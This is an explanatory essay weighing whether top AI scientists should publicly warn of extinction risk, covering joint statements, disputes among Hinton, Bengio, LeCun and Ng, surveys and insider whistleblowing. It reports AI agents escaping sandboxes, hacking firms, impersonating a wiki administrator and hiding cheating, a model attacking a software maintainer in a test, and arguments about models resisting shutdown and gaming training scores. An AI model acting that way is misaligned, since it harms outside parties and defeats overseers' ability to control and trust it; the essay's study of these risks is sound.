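# Should Leading AI Scientists Publicly Warn of Catastrophe and Extinction from AI?

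## What the scientists have said, and the argument for saying it

Since 2023, several of the most cited researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have told the public that the technology they helped build could kill very many people, or everyone. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, then at Meta. The three won it for their work on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and is the method behind nearly all current AI. LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, think the warnings are unfounded and do harm.

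The three laureates know the same mathematics and much the same experiments, so their disagreement is hard to explain by ignorance on either side. Bengio addressed it in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog essay from August 2023. Bengio argued that nobody has the statistics to settle the matter, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than people. Researchers have to rely on judgement instead, and Bengio thought that their judgement, including his own, was biased towards what they would like to be true of their work.

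The dispute mixes the question of whether the danger is real with the question of whether scientists should speak about it in public. A researcher who thinks the danger is remote could still want it discussed openly, and one who believes in it could expect public alarm to make things worse, for instance by persuading governments that AI is a weapon worth racing for.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes harm at least on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, including extinction. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It is one of several routes to catastrophe; another is a terrorist group using an AI model that is fully under its control to design a virus.

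A public warning can contain four different claims, and someone may be reliable on some but not others because each needs a different kind of support. Showing that a danger is possible requires a plausible mechanism. Saying how probable it is requires a forecast, saying what priority it deserves requires a comparison with other dangers, and saying what people should do about it requires some knowledge of how governments and companies behave.

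### The joint statements

Scientists have made most of their public case in five joint texts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023. Ten weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the argument at length that October in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of forbidden behaviours in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, and Hardin (2026)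 gives its full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

| Text | Danger named | Priority claimed | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilization, beside propaganda and job loss | Planning with "commensurate care and resources" | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; a government moratorium if companies do not stop quickly |
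| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | The same class as pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | Irreversible loss of control, mass death, extinction | At least one third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Licensing, proof of safety from developers, state power to halt development |
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Catastrophic or existential risk "within our lifetimes" | At least one third of AI research budgets for safety | Five red lines; registration of large models and training runs |
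| Hardin, on the statement of October 2025 | None in the statement; extinction, among others, in the accompanying release | None | No development of superintelligence until two conditions hold |

The table has no column for probability because none of the five texts includes an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. Some individuals have given estimates. Hinton, for example, sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years, according to Fortune (2026). Organisers have a reason to leave numbers out, since people who think the chance is 1% can then sign the same text as people who think it is 50%.

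The signatories of the pause letter wanted AI companies and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. The letter's page lists 31,810 signatures. Bengio signed, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not.

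In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the letter's earliest signatories what they had meant by signing. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic worry. One had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the names at the top gave the letter a chance of public impact.

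Most of these people worried about more immediate problems: false information, fraud, lost jobs, a few companies having too much power, and engineers releasing products they do not understand. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, who works on software quality, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue powerful AI.

Only about a quarter of the people approached responded, and those with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain themselves, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. But the interviews show that signing the pause letter does not prove that someone expects extinction, or even favours the pause, so the 31,810 signatures are not a count of people who hold the extinction view.

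The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that the organisers thought experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns, and wanted each expert to see how many others shared those concerns. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did.

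The sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, and a reader can accept that while thinking extinction by AI far less likely than nuclear war. The press release's headline makes the sentence even easier to over-read by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence also proposes no policy, which is probably why the heads of competing companies and the professors who wanted to regulate them both signed it.

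Someone who wants to know *how* AI could kill people has to go to the *Science* paper. Its 25 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Their mechanism runs roughly like this:

- Companies are building autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world.
- The reward signal that developers use in training usually captures their intention imperfectly, and the training data never covers every situation. A system can therefore end up with a goal that nobody wanted.
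- A capable system with such a goal could find it useful to win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers so that nobody can switch it off.
- It may not need to scheme. Companies, governments and armies that keep paying humans to check AI decisions may lose to rivals that do not, and so hand over power voluntarily.

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI development could end in large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", though they concede that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take. They argue for acting now because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They propose strict rules that would take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. Developers would also have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with checkable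 evidence that risks stay within agreed limits, as aircraft makers already do. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could support both measures.

The dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists began in the same month. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, convened the first near Oxford, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The participants agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers or regulators about any of this. The signatories included Hinton, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and a head of research at ByteDance, which shows that worry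 about catastrophe is not confined to the West.

The statements from later meetings were more concrete. In September 2024, the Venice group called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on emergency preparedness. In July 2025, the Shanghai group turned to current systems, writing that some "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. The London group of 2026 warned that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Unlike most of the claims these scientists have signed, this prediction can soon be tested.

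The Statement on Superintelligence makes the largest demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, and its website has since listed 134,015 signatures. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and five Nobel laureates were among the first signatories, along with the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

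Russell said that this was no ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That seems a generous reading, because nobody yet knows how to meet the safety condition, and until someone does, the proposal works as a ban. Nobody can say how long "broad scientific consensus" would take in a field whose three best-known laureates disagree on whether there is a problem.

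### The people behind the warnings

The basic idea is much older than 2023. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that at some stage we should expect machines to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they really want. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told Struckman and Kupiec that his textbook cites Wiener on this problem. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Stephen Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek raised the worry in a 2014 article in the newspaper *The Independent*. Russell has pressed it longer than almost anyone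 else of comparable standing in AI research. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he traces the problem to the field's practice of building machines to pursue fixed objectives that people cannot specify correctly. His and Bengio's names are on all five joint texts, and Hinton's is on all but the pause letter.

In 2023, people who had built the systems took up the idea. Hinton left Google at the start of May, after working there part-time for a decade. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, as the Boston television station WHDH reported. The newspaper's story could give the impression that he had left to criticise Google, and he corrected that impression the same day. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote on Twitter that he had left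 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

The correction affects how to take the warning. Hinton was not a whistleblower with inside knowledge of misconduct. He gave up a salary that made his opinions, including the favourable ones, harder to believe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes him telling *MIT Technology Review* that good things he had to say about Google would be "much more credible" from outside the company.

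In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*. At the banquet that December he spoke first of short-term risks, including new viruses and weapons that choose their own victims, and asked governments to give them urgent and forceful attention. Then he turned to the longer-term threat from digital beings more intelligent than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said, according to the text printed in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*. He added that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first. For this longer-term threat he asked only for research into how to stop such beings from wanting control, and he gave no probability.

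Bengio changed his mind more slowly, and he has described the process in detail. He read Russell's book before publication and understood the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and carried on as before. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. By the summer of 2023 he estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He also accepted Hinton's argument that machines would go beyond human level, because computers can share what they learn enormously faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. His reading on AI safety led him to conclude that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

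The BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he replied that he had never said so. He did admit, in his October 2026 open letter to the staff of AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe in order to keep doing the work he loved. This is a reason to discount reassurance from people who build AI, but a scientist who has staked a late career on warning also has a self-image to protect. Bengio has acknowledged this, and his 2023 essay criticises both people who are certain of doom and people who call the worry science fiction.

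Bengio has done more than sign letters. He chairs the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition brought together over 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026) team's announcement. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation with nearly $30 million in funding, according to The Decoder. Its central project is the Scientist AI, which Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero* as a system that explains and predicts but has no goals and takes no actions. Given some statements, it would estimate the probability that another is true. Developers could then attach it to an ordinary AI agent as a guardrail that blocks any action the Scientist AI estimates is likely to cause harm.

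In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He was by then very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). That month his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated towards goals that nobody had set. His optimism and his alarm can both be sincere, because he was optimistic about what engineers could build and alarmed by what companies are building.

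### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for speaking out has four premises:

1. The danger is credible.
2. These scientists are well placed to judge it.
3. Public warning makes a useful response likelier.
4. The side effects of warning do not outweigh that gain.

If all four premises are true, leading AI scientists should warn the public. Premises 1 and 2 are about the danger and who can assess it, and premises 3 and 4 are about speech and its consequences. Evidence for one pair does little to support the other, so even a proof that AI is dangerous would not show that open letters help.

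The choice of "credible" rather than "probable" in Premise 1 matters a great deal. Bengio uses the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Szilard's approach is better suited to deciding what to do, though Fermi's makes sense for deciding what to believe.

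Even a modest probability of catastrophe could be enough to justify warning. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody warns, *r* the fraction by which warnings reduce that chance, *L* the loss if catastrophe comes and *C* the harm from the warnings' side effects. Warning is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the chance of extinction is 10%, Hinton's lower figure, and all the warnings together reduce it only to 9.9%, they would save eight million lives on average in a world of eight billion people.

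The same calculation shows where the case is weak. With a loss that large, almost any guess at *p* makes the downsides of warning look small, so the case depends heavily on whether there are good grounds for the guess. And *r* could be negative. If warnings persuade investors and generals that AI is the most powerful technology in history, they may speed up the race that the scientists want to slow, and then a larger *p* makes the case for warning worse. The next sections test the four premises in turn, starting with the danger itself.

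## Is the danger credible, and who is placed to judge it?

AI scientists' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about a million. In December 2023 Ng, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, described one route to extinction and guessed the chance of each step:

- One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
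- The other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance access to nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

Multiplied together, these give one chance in 10 million over the next century.

In September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton whether AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Hinton answered that 10% was not unreasonable, but that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be smarter than themselves. The article's summary overstates his answer as "more than 10%". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), did put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026)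 reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

With eight billion people alive, Ng's figure implies 800 expected deaths and Hinton's 10% implies 800 million. These are averages over imagined futures, and in nearly all of those futures AI kills either nobody or everybody. Ng was talking about a century and Hinton about a decade, so Hinton's figure implies a yearly risk about ten million times Ng's.

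A warning can be worth giving at a probability far below Hinton's. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and all the warnings together cut it by a hundredth of its value. They would save 80,000 lives on average. At Ng's figure, the same relative cut would save eight, and fairly small side effects could outweigh that. The argument therefore works for most of the range between Ng's estimate and Hinton's, but not for all of it.

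It also proves little if the probability has no basis. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". Josh Marshall likewise argues, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, that AI researchers are putting probabilities on things they have no framework for. Ng had a similar worry about arguments that AI merely *could* kill everyone. He told the senators that he could no more prove AI harmless than prove that radio waves from Earth will not lead hostile aliens here.

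Marshall and Ball are right about the precision. But a scientist who decides not to warn the public is also acting on an estimate, usually an unstated one. A mechanism with some evidence for it could set the danger of AI apart from that of hostile aliens.

Ng at least showed his working, and he called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. One important assumption concerns whether other systems could guard against a leading system that goes wrong. If the fault comes from how its developers trained it, other systems with similar training may well share it, which would make them poor guards. Changing the first two guesses to 10% and 50% and keeping the third gives a chance of one in 2,000. These replacements are no better founded than Ng's numbers, but they show how easily the result can change 5,000-fold. Ng's calculation also covers only one scenario, so the chance of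 extinction by any route must be higher.

### LeCun's case

In 2023 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Three years later he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

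LeCun starts from what current models cannot do. In a 2026 Axios interview reported by Capacity, he described AI tools as "still not very good at reasoning" and recalled that researchers have long been too optimistic about when machines would overtake people. In a speech in Seoul that October, he argued that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and does not understand the physical world (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered. He also expects progress to come gradually across many fields, which would rule out the sudden arrival of a machine that can dominate everyone.

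Mathematics and software development are a large exception. A system that excels at software can break into other people's computers without understanding the physical world. LeCun's point is a stronger argument against the risk of extinction, which would probably require acting through laboratories, factories or weapons, than against the risk of catastrophe in the wider sense. Gradual progress also helps only if people use the time. In their *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe a route to losing control that is itself gradual, in which companies and armies hand over decisions bit by bit because their rivals do.

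LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring with it a desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people this desire, and that machines, which did not evolve, will lack it unless somebody builds it in.

Bengio answers, in his September 2026 essay on why agents lie and cheat, that staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a system that is good at reaching goals will tend to take them even without such a drive. Researchers call these steps instrumental goals. For example, an agent cannot finish its task after somebody switches it off. Bengio adds that models first learn by imitating text that people wrote, which is full of self-preservation. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for what training produces and does not claim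 that the systems are conscious.

This answers LeCun's point about evolution. It doesn't establish how closely real systems resemble the ideal goal-seeker in the argument, and we can learn that only by observing them.

Finally, LeCun trusts engineering to make AI safe. He told the audience in Seoul that developers can tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. The history of aviation supports his view, since early aircraft were deadly and engineers made them safe without anyone first proving it was possible.

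But an AI model, unlike an aircraft wing, might behave better when it is being inspected. 董 reports Bengio's warning that when companies train away the bad behaviour they catch, they may be selecting models that cheat without getting caught. Aircraft makers also learn from crashes, but nobody would be able to learn from a complete loss of control over AI.

### The agents that left their test environments

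In 2026, both sides got real cases to argue about. Companies test AI agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to be sealed. In July, OpenAI agents escaped theirs and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand, and that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments.

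In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. From 26 May, some of them posed as the site's administrator, using a nearly identical username containing one Cyrillic letter. Moody notes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that OpenAI seems to have known about this months before the public did.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Ball's article that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The engineers could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs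 the AI company Cohere, also blames weak containment and sees no inner drive towards autonomy, though he considers these models the most powerful cyberweapons ever made.

Bengio told the UN Security Council that, in the same events, agents had acted "against instructions", tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In *Time*, he called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI (*AI Is at a Turning Point*, 2026). He expects such behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless companies change how they train their models.

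LeCun's and Bengio's accounts are more compatible than either suggests. The agents pursued their tasks, as LeCun maintains, and broke the limits around those tasks, as Bengio maintains. An insecure sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked someone.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps distinguish between the explanations. The institute ran it in July with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not drop, which suggests that the model was not attacking because it mistook the internet for part of an exercise. The institute published these results in October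 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

The same report partly supports LeCun, because newer Claude models attacked less often. Their output also referred more often to being in a test, so nobody can be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

LeCun's explanation also weakens an earlier prediction of his. Fortune (2023) reported his confidence that people "are not stupid enough" to hand vast power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. The 2026 escapes happened during testing, so that prediction has not failed outright. But it depended on companies testing competently, and LeCun now thinks many of them do not understand basic cybersecurity. He called the incidents "totally preventable", which is reassuring only if the companies stop similar ones from happening.

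### From a hacked website to extinction

None of these incidents came close to killing anyone, and the warnings are weakest in explaining how AI could go from such incidents to causing extinction. CNN asked Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, how AI could lead to extinction. He pointed to the OpenAI hacking. Ball objected that anyone who read the news could have given that answer.

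Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says he does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen anyone do this well. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt he knows, but finds its account of how AI would kill everyone weak. He thinks that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

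Those who warn of catastrophe often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves. Hinton similarly argues that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have countless ways to do it, including engineered viruses, so developers need to make sure it does not want to. But the chess analogy would work equally well for any imagined superior opponent. It also assumes that intelligence counts for as much in the world as it does in chess, where both players start with equal pieces and the beginner cannot shut the opponent down.

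Marcus's objection therefore seriously weakens confident claims about extinction. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, because that would require far fewer steps.

Other prominent researchers hold views closer to LeCun's. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that people who see a machine do one thing well wrongly assume it has the wider competence a person would have. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled 80 fellows of the main American AI association in 2016 and found that 92.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never to come. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, told *The Guardian* in 2023 that most AI research aims to make lives longer, healthier and easier, and that people can use the same tools against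 those who misuse them.

### What surveys of researchers found

Famous scientists on either side may not be representative of the field, so surveys are useful. The largest well-known survey, conducted in autumn 2023, is now mostly of historical interest. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%.

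Survey respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was also 5% when the question was limited to the next 100 years. A different random group, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. Yet about two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

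The 10% figure is a reason to doubt all three. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Apparently, the respondents had no firm probabilities in mind and the wording of the questions affected their answers. The 5% is also not an estimate of extinction risk, because people could be disempowered without dying. And researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about its future. Still, the survey shows that thousands of ordinary AI researchers, most of them with no public profile as critics, did not treat the danger as negligible.

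Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, which underlies Bengio's reply to LeCun. The least worried experts tended to know least about such concepts. The sample is too small and too loosely drawn to show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments, but it does suggest that many experts who dismiss the danger have never encountered the main argument for it.

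### What counts as expertise

People who build AI models know things that others do not. 董 reports Bengio's view that scientists inside the companies often see risks months before the public gets a model, so their opinions are essential. Marcus partly agrees, writing that insiders can testify to what people in their companies think, but that there is less reason to believe they understand how the world works beyond their technical field. Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable. He mentions Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness, which dismay cognitive scientists, and the forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

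Marcus's distinction is useful. Hubinger's report that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is strong evidence, much stronger than his estimate of the chance of extinction. But no other profession has the knowledge to estimate that chance either. Epidemiologists and military planners know a good deal about how societies break down, but they have never studied an opponent more capable than people.

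Good forecasters might judge the danger better than people who build AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists debate for months with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute later checked some of the shorter-range predictions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times Ng's figure, and amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

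### What insiders gain and lose by speaking

Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and published a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc, Coxon thinks their safety work is inadequate given the pressure of the race between AI companies, though he did not call it fake. He also thinks researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In the post, which Marcus quotes, Coxon claimed that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views within days.

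Colleagues backed him. Hubinger gave his estimate in a reply confirming that Anthropic's staff "really do earnestly believe" it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

Paul Christiano's support carries particular weight because he helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Christiano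 worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. Both statements are about losing control, which need not end in extinction.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, is scornful of people like Coxon. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young staff at these companies are not really engineers and swap science-fiction ideas as Parisians did in the cafés of the 1920s. Those who resign to feel virtuous, he said, already have their stock options. This description does not fit Coxon well, and it fits Christiano and Hinton even less. Coxon did technical work, and he told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested.

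LeCun blames effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, for what he calls "paranoia" inside the companies. His criticism has some merit, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. A safety team's average estimate of the danger therefore partly reflects who applied.

The sceptics also have a stake. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works, and it benefits if investors believe that language models are a dead end. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. These interests do not make their arguments wrong, but because people on both sides have a stake, a reader cannot settle the matter by discounting everyone who has one.

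Silence is harder to interpret, because employees can be punished for speaking. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, endorsed by Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The staff named dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws do not help because they cover illegal acts, while many of these risks involve no illegal act. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail. Weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company.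 OpenAI then dropped the terms.

The dispute returned on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject that account. Korbak believed OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and he considered talking to METR part of his job.

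Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the evidence is in private messages. Whichever version is true, colleagues who watched three people lose their jobs have a new reason to be careful, and the three wrote that they feared open disagreement about safety had already suffered. If it has, the public will hear mainly from people who have left, as Hinton did before he spoke freely, and will know less about what current employees believe.

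## What the warnings did to public opinion and policy

According to Premise 3, public warning makes a useful response more likely. A warning could succeed by giving people better-founded beliefs about AI, or by leading governments and companies to take measures they otherwise would not.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and about 120 AI researchers to rate 18 risks, from algorithmic bias to the collapse of civilisation. The voters thought the risks were both more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether researchers play down dangers they help to create or voters overreact to frightening topics such as terrorism. If the researchers are closer to the truth, warnings that only make the public more afraid will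 make its beliefs less accurate.

Policy measures are easier to count than beliefs, but it is hard to know whether the warnings caused them, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 if Hinton and Bengio had stayed silent. The next best evidence is an official citing the scientists' warnings as a reason for acting. Without that, we know only that a measure came after the warnings.

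### Public opinion

The most famous warnings had no visible effect on the share of Americans concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race, which the polling company YouGov has tracked since April 2023. That month, shortly after the pause letter, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Hinton then left Google, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and Britain held a summit on the dangers of AI. In November the figure was 43% (YouGov 2023). It was down to 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov 2025).

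People can be concerned about something they think very unlikely, though, if it would be bad enough. In the April 2023 poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

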